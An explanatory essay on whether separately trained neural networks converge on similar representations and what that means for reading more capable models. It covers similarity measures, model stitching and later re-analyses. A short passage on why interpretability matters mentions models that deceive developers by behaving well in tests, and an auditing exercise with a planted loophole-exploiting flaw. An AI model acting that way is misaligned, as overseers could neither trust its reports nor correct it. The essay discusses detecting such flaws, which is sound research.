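# Representational Convergence and Whether Stronger AI Models Will Stay Readable

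## The argument from similar networks to readable successors

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using long lists of numbers. When researchers feed the same inputs to two networks and compare the lists, they often find that both networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, even when different teams trained them on different data. Four researchers at MIT argued in 2024 that this similarity is not a coincidence, and called their idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), it prompted a lively debate and much further research.

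The debate matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers can already find some human concepts inside today's models. Some people hope that convergence will preserve such concepts even in models that surpass people, so that interpretability will keep working. Others think the networks are similar because people train them on similar data in similar ways, and that the similarity could disappear once this changes.

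### Training, representations, features and circuits

A network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training starts with random weights. A program gives the network an example, such as a sentence with the last word missing, measures the error in its prediction, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions the predictions are good, although no programmer has written a rule for grammar or for recognising dogs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares training such networks, including his company's own, to growing a plant. The grower chooses the water, the light and the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

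A *representation* is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes inside itself for a given input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it as a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. Comparing two networks number by number is rarely useful, since their vectors may differ in length and may hold the same information in different positions. Huh and colleagues therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. They use a kernel, the table of all inner products *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩. An inner product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results, and a large value means that the network treats the two inputs as similar. Some invented vectors for three photographs make this concrete:

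| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Wolf | (3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Truck | (0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) |

In both networks, the inner product is 9 for dog and wolf, 3 for dog and truck, and 0 for wolf and truck. The kernels are therefore identical even though the vectors look different, and in this sense the two networks represent the photographs alike.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction, or particular weighted mix of the numbers, in its representation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, and found units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. To test this reading, the team generated images that would excite a unit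 as much as possible, and got curves. They also rotated photographs that excited one unit, and its response faded while the unit for the next orientation took over. Finally, they set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. In language models, features can be more specific. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of the company's model Claude, and when they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

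A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out one identifiable computation. The incoming weights of one unit in InceptionV1 show that it detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and car windows in the upper part. Amodei describes a circuit that Claude uses when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

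### Why people want to look inside

Developers mostly judge a model by what it does, which works fairly well for ordinary faults but badly for deception. A model that was misleading its developers would presumably also behave well in their tests. Amodei likens the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, makes the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he argues that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive, including about how intelligent it is.

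Looking inside a model would give people a second source of evidence. Anthropic tested this in an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, for instance a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Because the team that planted the flaw knew what it was, the exercise was practice for the harder case of finding a flaw that nobody planted.

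Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and they had only begun to understand a single vision model. It therefore matters a great deal whether this work has to start again with each new model. They compare the problem to one in biology. If every species had cells with completely different organelles, it would make little sense to study cells in general, and biologists would limit themselves to a few important species. If networks are like that, researchers will have to pick a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. If the same features and circuits recur everywhere, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and use it to study the next model.

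### The argument in four premises

The hope that stronger models will stay readable rarely comes as an explicit argument. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Capable networks that people train separately represent things alike.
2. They grow more alike as they grow more capable.
3. What they share is readable by people.
4. Whatever causes this will still act on more capable successors.

Therefore, more capable successors will stay readable.

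Premises 1 and 2 are claims about measurements, and Huh and colleagues defend both. They report that vision models that do well on more tasks have representations more similar to each other, and that language models that predict text better have representations more similar to those of vision models. *Similar* here means having similar kernels, as in the table above. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

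Premise 3 therefore needs its own evidence. A matching kernel shows that two networks sort dogs, wolves and trucks in the same way, but not which properties they sort by or whether a person could name those properties. That evidence has to come from people who looked inside networks and recognised what they found, as Olah and colleagues did with curves and cars.

Premise 4 is the only one about the future. Huh and colleagues offer three causes of convergence, all of which should grow stronger with scale. Fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks than for one that does a few. A larger network is more likely to reach the best available representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, which narrows the range further. The argument also assumes that successors will be the kind of system on which these causes act.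 In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar assumption. He expects future systems to be to a significant extent scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons from today's models remain relevant, though he is discussing safety techniques in general and does not appeal to convergence. Finally, the causes must keep representations readable as well as similar, because successors could have similar representations that no person can understand.

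### What it takes for a model to be readable

Much of the disagreement depends on what *readable* means. Here a model counts as readable if people have or can learn its concepts, their tools can recover those concepts from the network, and the whole is small enough to survey.

A concept can meet the condition on concepts even if people did not have it beforehand. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that made no sense to them at first. These units detect fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The team had not expected such a feature, but found it simple once they saw it. There may be limits to this kind of learning. In the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo imagines a present-day physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and has to explain to the locals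 how they work.

Familiar concepts can also be hard to find in a network. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and explain them by superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons that also do other work. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic. Anthropic and others made progress with the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can recognise many of these features, such as the concept of hedging or hesitating. Such a tool might still miss something that matters, even if the model's concepts are human ones.

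Size is the remaining obstacle. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Nobody can read a list that long, so Anthropic has an AI system describe the features, and people rely on its descriptions. Olah has long expected a readable version of a network to be large. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reports the idea that one could translate a network into code that people understand, faithful to the original and perhaps as big as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers maintain that kernel without any one of them needing to know all of it. How much of a model people need to examine depends on their purpose. One circuit may be enough to explain how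 it answers a question about Dallas, but ruling out that it deceives anyone would require knowing that the unexamined parts contain nothing relevant.

### The rival reading

Separately trained networks may also form similar representations because they share human data, architectures and training methods. If so, their similarity is weak evidence about systems that differ in these respects or are more capable than people.

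"Human data" includes more than text. People chose what to photograph and how to frame it, wrote the captions, and built the instruments that took the measurements. A vision model and a language model may have no files in common and still both learn from records of things people care about. On this reading, that shared source explains why both form something like the concept of a dog, without assuming that every intelligent system would.

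*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) develops the idea with a comparison from evolution. Sharks, dolphins and extinct ichthyosaurs evolved nearly the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. But the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas without one and look nothing like sharks. Similarly, some concepts may depend on very few conditions and others on many. Any learner in this universe meets objects that persist and has reason to save computation. Only some learners work at the scale of metres and seconds or depend mainly on vision, and only those that study people or learn from human data would have much use for the concepts of chairs or promises. On this account, the convergence is real and useful, but it may fail when the architecture or training changes.

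Huh and colleagues concede part of this when they list the limitations of their hypothesis. They note that AI researchers often design systems to reason and perform like people, which could push models toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also cite the "hardware lottery", in which methods tend to succeed because they suit the available chips. And they restrict their claim to systems that must perform well on many tasks, since a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

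### Who draws the conclusion and who disputes it

Huh and colleagues discuss consequences of convergence such as training on images and text together, translating between kinds of data, and a possible decline in false statements as models grow. They do not argue from convergence that stronger models will stay readable.

AISafety.info's introductory article *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* gives the plainest version of the optimistic conclusion. The hypothesis is that the world itself favours certain summaries, which many different learners would arrive at. If superintelligences reliably use roughly the same concepts as people, the article argues, there is "no fundamental barrier" to interpreting them, and people might even be able to edit their goals. The claim is conditional, and the article notes that there are no data for generally superhuman systems. Olah and colleagues were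 more guarded. They suspected that the same features and circuits form across models, but called their evidence anecdotal and thought the study of circuits could survive if they were wrong. Amodei is also optimistic about reading advanced models, and in 2025 bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he based the bet on progress in interpretability tools, not on convergence between networks.

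Yudkowsky rejects premise 3. In *AGI Ruin* he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and expects that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not translate into human thinking even if people could see past the numbers that encode them. His view is compatible with premises 1 and 2, because many networks could be alien in the same way.

Del Rivo takes an intermediate position that depends on the kind of concept. Concepts for everyday things will probably stay shared, since there may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features people already use. In physics and mathematics, people keep replacing their concepts, and a system that surpasses them will probably do the same. It may also invent special-purpose concepts for fields that people have never thought about, much as the inventors of chess had to invent the pawn. Del Rivo adds that the true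 structure of the world may be very unlike the human picture of it. If so, networks that converge on the truth will move away from human concepts and become less readable, contrary to the optimistic argument. Olah, in Hubinger's account, likewise expected concepts to become clearer up to about human level and alien beyond it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* challenges premise 4. Even if today's networks agree, agree more as they improve, and people recognise much of what they share, this may not last. The essay's example is an image classifier that recognises apples as reliably as a person does, but reports a toaster when someone alters the picture by an amount that people can barely see. The essay treats this as a sign that the human and machine concepts of an apple coincide on ordinary photographs but differ on altered ones.

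## The Platonic representation hypothesis and its evidence

The current debate about premises 1 and 2, that capable networks represent things in similar ways and become more similar as they improve, largely dates to 2024, when Huh and colleagues published their hypothesis. They published it as a position paper, which argues for a thesis, and much of the paper surveys earlier results. It contains few new measurements, and their results depend on how one compares two networks.

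### Comparing networks through their kernels

The kernel, the table of inner products from the previous section, doesn't depend on where in its vectors a network stores each piece of information. Shuffling the numbers in every vector in the same way, or rotating all the vectors together, changes the representation but leaves every inner product unchanged. In Quanta Magazine, Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described comparing kernels as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

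A similarity measure turns two kernels into one score. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that this score should ignore the overall scale of the vectors. It should also ignore rotations, since reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what the network computes. But it should not ignore every linear change, such as stretching some directions and shrinking others. Otherwise it would be useless for wide networks, because all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are test inputs would get the same score.

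The measure they proposed for networks, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts by subtracting the average vector from every vector in each network. If *K̄* and *L̄* are the kernels of the two networks after this step, then

CKA = ⟨*K̄*, *L̄*⟩ / (‖*K̄*‖ ‖*L̄*‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The denominator adjusts for the size of each table, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Every pair of inputs contributes to the score, including unrelated pairs. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, an early sign of premise 2. They also found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.

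Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest together. For each input *i*, let *N*ᴬ(*i*) be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in network A, and *N*ᴮ(*i*) the same for network B. With *n* inputs,

neighbour overlap = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)|

This score is the average share of neighbours the two networks have in common. Two unrelated networks still share some by chance, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that their expected score is *k*/(*n* − 1).

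An invented example with four inputs on a line shows how much both measures can miss:

| Input | Position in model A | Position in model B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | Q |
| Q | 1 | 5 | P |
| R | 10 | 100 | S |
| S | 12 | 101 | R |

Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 is 1. The full ranking of the other inputs by distance from each input is also the same. Yet the ratio of the two short distances, P to Q and R to S, is 1:2 in model A and 5:1 in model B. This difference also has little effect on CKA, which is about 0.98, because the wide gap between the two pairs outweighs the distances within them.

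The two measures can also disagree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can distort all the distances in a representation without changing their order. Every input then keeps the same neighbours, but CKA can drop, in some cases close to zero. Whether two networks count as similar can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another with a small new layer, then trains only that new layer. The *stitching penalty* is how much higher the combined network's error is than that of the network that supplied the late layers. If the penalty is small, the two representations are compatible at that point.

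The connecting layer has to be simple, usually a linear map, since a powerful one could learn to perform the missing computation itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by stitching the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one. This raised error substantially, so the connecting layer was not making up for the untrained layers. When they stitched image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, error rose by at most 3 percentage points. It rose by at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. For this second kind of pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the networks.

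Part of this discrepancy arises because the methods measure different things. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector in a representation lowers CKA, even though the useful information is unchanged, while a stitching layer can simply ignore the extra numbers. Stitching can also show that one network's representation is better than another's. Bansal and colleagues improved a weaker network by plugging in early layers from a network trained on more data, whereas a symmetric score could only have shown that the two networks differed. However, stitching results depend on the task. A low penalty means that the information needed for that task is present in a form that a linear map can use, but the representations may still differ greatly in other ways.

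Bansal and colleagues described two extremes, a "snowflakes" scenario in which every successful network works in its own way and an "Anna Karenina" scenario in which they all arrive at roughly the same representation. The second name refers to Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Bansal and colleagues took their results as evidence for the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Huh and colleagues further propose that the shared representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data.

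### The measurements of 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Sixty were ResNets, an established design for image networks, trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell pairs of inputs that belong together from pairs that do not. Seventeen were vision transformers, a newer design, and one was a ResNet with random weights. The team tested every model on 19 image classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best performance in the collection. They then measured neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few.

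This fits premise 2, but the models differed in training data as well as capability. Many of the ResNets were trained on synthetic images, which would probably make them both worse at real photographs and different in how they represent them. The training data may therefore explain part of the trend.

According to Quanta Magazine, models trained on the same data might grow more similar only because they get better at learning that dataset's quirks. If models trained on entirely different kinds of data also converge, as with vision and language models, the world that the data represent becomes a more plausible cause. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says the two kinds of model agree "because they're both shadows of the same world".

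For this test Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision transformers trained in five different ways and the captions to language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Neither kind of model can process the other's input, but each caption belongs to a picture, so one can ask whether the captions nearest to a given caption belong to the pictures nearest to its picture. The procedure had several steps:

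1. For each layer of a vision model, take the vector that summarises the whole image. For each layer of a language model, average the vectors of all the words in the caption.
2. Cut off extreme values, which are common in transformers, and scale all vectors to the same length.
3. Compute neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, and keep the highest score.

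Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. The CLIP models, which had learned from images together with text, had the highest agreement, but their scores fell after further training on image classification alone. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

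The highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, a tenth of a neighbour. The agreement is well above chance, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

Some choices in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also favoured finding a trend. The paper first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. It then switched to neighbour overlap, on the grounds that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but the paper still settled on this measure after another had shown little. To see what made the difference, it tested a hybrid that applies CKA only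 to near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood narrowed. The paper also averaged the word vectors, whereas using only the last word's vector gave no strong signal. It kept the best score from many layer pairs, which Gröger and colleagues later showed inflates scores.

Later scores on the same 1,024 pairs show that, with suitable training, a modest text model can agree with a vision model more than a far more capable one does. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared many text models with DINOv2. The best ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154. Their own text model, which has 109 million parameters and is about 660 times smaller, scored 0.184. It was trained to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. A small model trained on the same text for ordinary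 next-word prediction scored only about 0.11. The descriptions were unusually favourable training data, because an image-captioning system had written two of the three for each image.

Huh and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments to support their thesis. In one, a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them. Another joined the part of one network that processes English to the part of a different network that produces French, without training a connecting layer. Other cited work found individual neurons that recur across vision models and similarities between networks and brains. These results don't depend on neighbour overlap, which makes the general claim of similarity more credible. They provide less support for premise 2, because most show that two particular models are compatible,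 not that compatibility grows with capability.

Researchers still disagree about the choice of data. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four members of the team, told Quanta Magazine that pictures and captions on Wikipedia contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see has no good translation into words. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago said more generally that results on one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one. Isola answered that science looks for universals, so he finds cases where models agree more informative than cases where they don't. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but anyone making a forecast about future models also needs to know how often models disagree.

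### Three pressures toward agreement

Huh and colleagues propose three causes for the trend, and they call the first the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. A network that only has to separate cats from dogs could rely on ear shape, but one that also has to judge distance, name materials and predict movement needs a representation that works for all of these tasks. Fewer representations work for a larger set of tasks, so two networks that can do all of them are more likely to have similar representations. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text involves a very large set of tasks, because it draws on grammar, facts and reasoning.

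The *capacity hypothesis* holds that larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. Suppose one representation is best for a given training goal. Two small networks may both be unable to reach it and end up with different approximations. Larger networks, even of different designs, are more likely to be capable of reaching it, and good training then leads them there. For networks with different training goals, the argument also assumes that those goals have similar best solutions.

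Networks that give identical answers could still compute them differently, and a large network has more ways of doing so than a small one. The *simplicity bias hypothesis* is meant to explain why larger networks would converge despite this. Training tends to find simple solutions, partly because developers penalise large weights and partly because of how neural networks learn even without that penalty. If this tendency strengthens with size, training will lead larger networks to a smaller set of simple solutions, even though more solutions are available.

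The three pressures are not equally well supported, and they depend on one another. Shi and colleagues show why tasks and data alone cannot produce convergence. Many networks produce their answer by applying a final linear layer to a representation. Stretching the representation in some directions and undoing the stretch in the final layer changes the distances between inputs in the representation but leaves every answer the same. More examples of the task therefore cannot distinguish the two versions.

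They tested this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of training runs at each sample size met the team's standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. None of 500 pairs met it in the limit of unlimited data either. With the penalty, which favours simpler solutions, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples on. But in larger image networks trained on 250,000 images without the penalty, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, contrary to the team's prediction. The stretching problem is real in principle, but may matter less for neighbours in practical networks than in the simple model.

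### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The hypothesis also claims that convergence leads to a statistical model of reality. To make this precise, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world and prove that certain networks trained in it would have the same kernel. They present the result as one candidate for the shared representation and acknowledge that other assumptions could lead to different ones.

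The world is a sequence of separate events, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A camera turns each event into an image *x*, and a writer turns it into a sentence *y*. Both kinds of observation are deterministic and one-to-one, so an event always gives the same image and the same sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence.

*Co-occurrence* is measured by *P*(*a*, *b*), the probability that observations *a* and *b* appear together within a short window of time. *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities that each appears at all. A contrastive learner receives positive pairs, which occurred close together and are drawn with probability *P*(*a*, *b*), and negative pairs, whose two observations are drawn independently, with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). It has to tell from the two observations whether a pair is positive or negative.

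If a fraction *p* of the pairs are positive, the best possible estimate of the odds follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that the pair is positive = *p* *P*(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *p*) *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)]

Taking logarithms separates this into two parts:

log odds = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + log [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

The first part is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of *a* and *b*. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If each occurs 10% of the time, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they occur together 3% of the time instead, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero means the two are unrelated, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often than they would by chance. The second part is a constant that depends only on how the trainer mixed the pairs.

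In the learners that Huh and colleagues consider, the network's estimate of the log odds is the inner product of its two vectors. With enough data and successful training, therefore,

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant

The left side is the kernel, so the learner ends up with a kernel that equals PMI apart from a constant. This is possible only if inner products can produce the table of PMI values, which isn't true of every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that they can if the world is smooth enough. Their proof covers only worlds in which no two different events occur together more often than chance, which excludes the example just given. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect that one could relax it, since networks could converge without matching PMI exactly.

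The argument first uses the one-to-one assumption here. Because every event has exactly one image and one sentence, two images occur together exactly as often as the events they depict, and so do the two corresponding sentences. PMI is therefore the same whether it is computed from events, images or sentences, so a network trained only on images and another trained only on sentences must end up with the same kernel, apart from constants.

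This conclusion is strong because it implies that every distance would be the same in both networks, as Shi and colleagues point out. The squared distance between two vectors is *K*(*a*, *a*) + *K*(*b*, *b*) − 2*K*(*a*, *b*), so a constant added to every entry cancels out. Neighbour overlap, the main evidence for the hypothesis, cannot show whether distances match, because the two models in the four-input example have a perfect score even though their distances differ.

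### When several events share one description

Real captions leave things out, and the derivation fails as soon as two different events receive the same caption. Suppose that a running dog, a sleeping dog and the sea each make up 10% of events. The running dog is often near the sea and the sleeping dog hardly ever is. A photograph distinguishes the two dogs, but the caption for both is "a dog":

| Pair | Occur together | Expected by chance | PMI |
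|---|---|---|---|
| Running dog and sea | 3% | 1% | 1.10 |
| Sleeping dog and sea | 0.1% | 1% | −2.30 |
| "A dog" and sea | 3.1% | 2% | 0.44 |

A perfectly trained image network gives the two dogs very different values for their relation to the sea. A text network, even if perfectly trained, gives both dogs the same value, 0.44, which matches neither of the image network's values. More captions of the same kind would only reinforce that value.

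Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words and images cannot always convey the same information. Words cannot fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the network with the poorer input converges on the other only up to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and by the networks' capacity. To test this, they had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher agreement with the vision models. This supports the idea that missing information explains part of the gap between 0.16 and 1, but it doesn't show how much.

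"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests colour, where the gap between image and text is smaller. The paper measures how often colours occur side by side in 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs, then arranges the colours so that those often found together are close to each other. It also arranges 20 colour words according to the representations of two language models. Both arrangements roughly match a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This shows that co-occurrence in images and in text can lead to the same structure, and one of the language models had not learned by contrastive training. But 20 colours are a small and favourable case, since their relations are simple and people's names for them follow perception closely.

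The derivation also covers fewer kinds of training than the hypothesis does. Most language models learn to predict the next word, not to tell positive pairs from negative ones. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction does not determine the kernel. The model scores each possible next word by an inner product between a vector for the text so far and a vector for the word. Stretching all the text vectors and changing the word vectors to compensate alters the inner products between texts but leaves every prediction the same. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, even two common contrastive methods would agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. Neighbour overlap would then be perfect, but CKA would stay below 1 however much data the networks received.

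Balestriero and LeCun offer a proof of convergence for another family of networks, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to represent two views of the same thing similarly, with a second requirement that stops it from representing everything identically. The proof shows that JEPAs trained separately on images and on text agree up to a rotation if their pairs of views link the same states of the world and if training has only one best solution, apart from rotations. One version allows a scene to have many differently worded captions, but each caption must still determine the scene. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real captions do not.

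Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the theorem therefore does not apply to the experiments it is supposed to explain. Li also identifies a problem in the ideal case, where both views in a pair always show the same state and fully determine it. Training then rewards the network for representing each state consistently, but the pairs do not indicate which different states belong near each other, so almost any arrangement of the states is equally good. With 60 states and eight numbers per vector, the best solutions form a family with 436 free dimensions, only 28 of which come from rotations. The problem can be avoided if some pairs link different but related states, as the theorem's general form allows, but one must then show that there is only one best solution. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that some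 training pairs produce more agreement than others, but there is still no proof that covers networks trained on real pictures and ordinary captions.

Philosophers and other critics have questioned the endpoint itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. The PMI kernel partly answers this objection, because a representation can have that kernel. But the kernel contains only how often pairs of events occur together. This is much less than a full model of reality and leaves out, for instance, which event caused the other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on the philosophy of mind to argue that similarity between models is not enough to support strong conclusions about the structure of reality.

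### Which systems the hypothesis covers, and what should follow

Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks, which excludes a program that only predicts protein structures or only keeps a car in its lane. They expect the shortcuts that suit such specialized systems to matter more if computing power or energy becomes scarce. They also report that not every field shows the trend toward convergence. Robotics, for example, has no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because robots are expensive and slow and so produce little varied data. Researchers' tendency to aim for human-like systems could also explain the measured convergence.

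Huh and colleagues also expect scale to produce convergence whatever the method, though some methods will need far more resources than others. Their prediction that larger models will make fewer false statements holds only if the training data are varied and complete enough. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reproduce them. They do not list readability among the consequences of convergence.

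An exact match between kernels would still help people read networks. If two networks have identical kernels on a set of inputs, one representation is a rotation of the other, apart from unused dimensions. Any feature that is a direction in the first network then has a corresponding direction in the second. In the previous section's table of dog, wolf and truck, the second number in network A and the first number in network B both take the values 1, 0 and 3. Someone who had worked out what that number stands for in A would only need to find the rotation to read it in B. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 does not guarantee that such a rotation exists.

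## What still converges when the measurements are redone

In the 2024 experiment, vision and language models shared at most 16% of their nearest neighbours, but the share rose as the language models improved. Several teams redid the measurements in 2026 to check how much similarity chance alone would produce, how the results changed with far more pictures and captions, and whether newer models continued the trend. They reached different conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of similarity.

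### How unrelated networks can score high

Gröger and colleagues identify two ways in which large networks can get high similarity scores without representing anything alike. The first comes from width, the number *d* of entries in each vector. Suppose two networks produce only random numbers. Long random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two different vectors is small compared with that of a vector with itself. Both kernels then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else, so CKA gives them a high similarity score.

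For such random vectors and *n* inputs, the chance level of CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, two random networks would score about 0.11 if their vectors had 128 entries and 0.5 if they had 1,024. In the models from the 2024 experiment, the ratio *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. Real representations vary in fewer directions than random numbers do, so their chance levels are lower. But Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two networks share a real but weak signal, CKA on a fixed set of inputs approaches 1 as the networks get wider. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on width.

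The other source of inflation is depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, as in the 2024 experiment. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores. The highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, so deeper networks tend to score higher even if none of their layers are related. In simulations with random data, the highest CKA score rose as Gröger and colleagues increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

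Calibration corrects for both effects by running the same procedure on mismatched inputs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption, with the same shuffle for all layers, and again keep the highest score. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
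4. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*.

Shuffling removes only the connection between pictures and captions, leaving the width, the depth and every vector unchanged. The correction can change which networks look most alike. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the small models now look more alike than the large ones.

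### Whether global similarity grows with capability

Gröger and colleagues applied calibration to 204 pairs, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. They then correlated each measure's score with the capability of the language models. Calibration reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They also tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances, and found no similarity above chance. Pairs with more capable language models agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

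Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis because Aristotle wrote about how things relate to one another. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, which also requires agreement on distances. They present the CKA result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not as proof that there is none.

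Shi and colleagues reply that calibration itself can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest where the inputs vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best. A large model can therefore lose most of its score because of one layer that has little to do with the match. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

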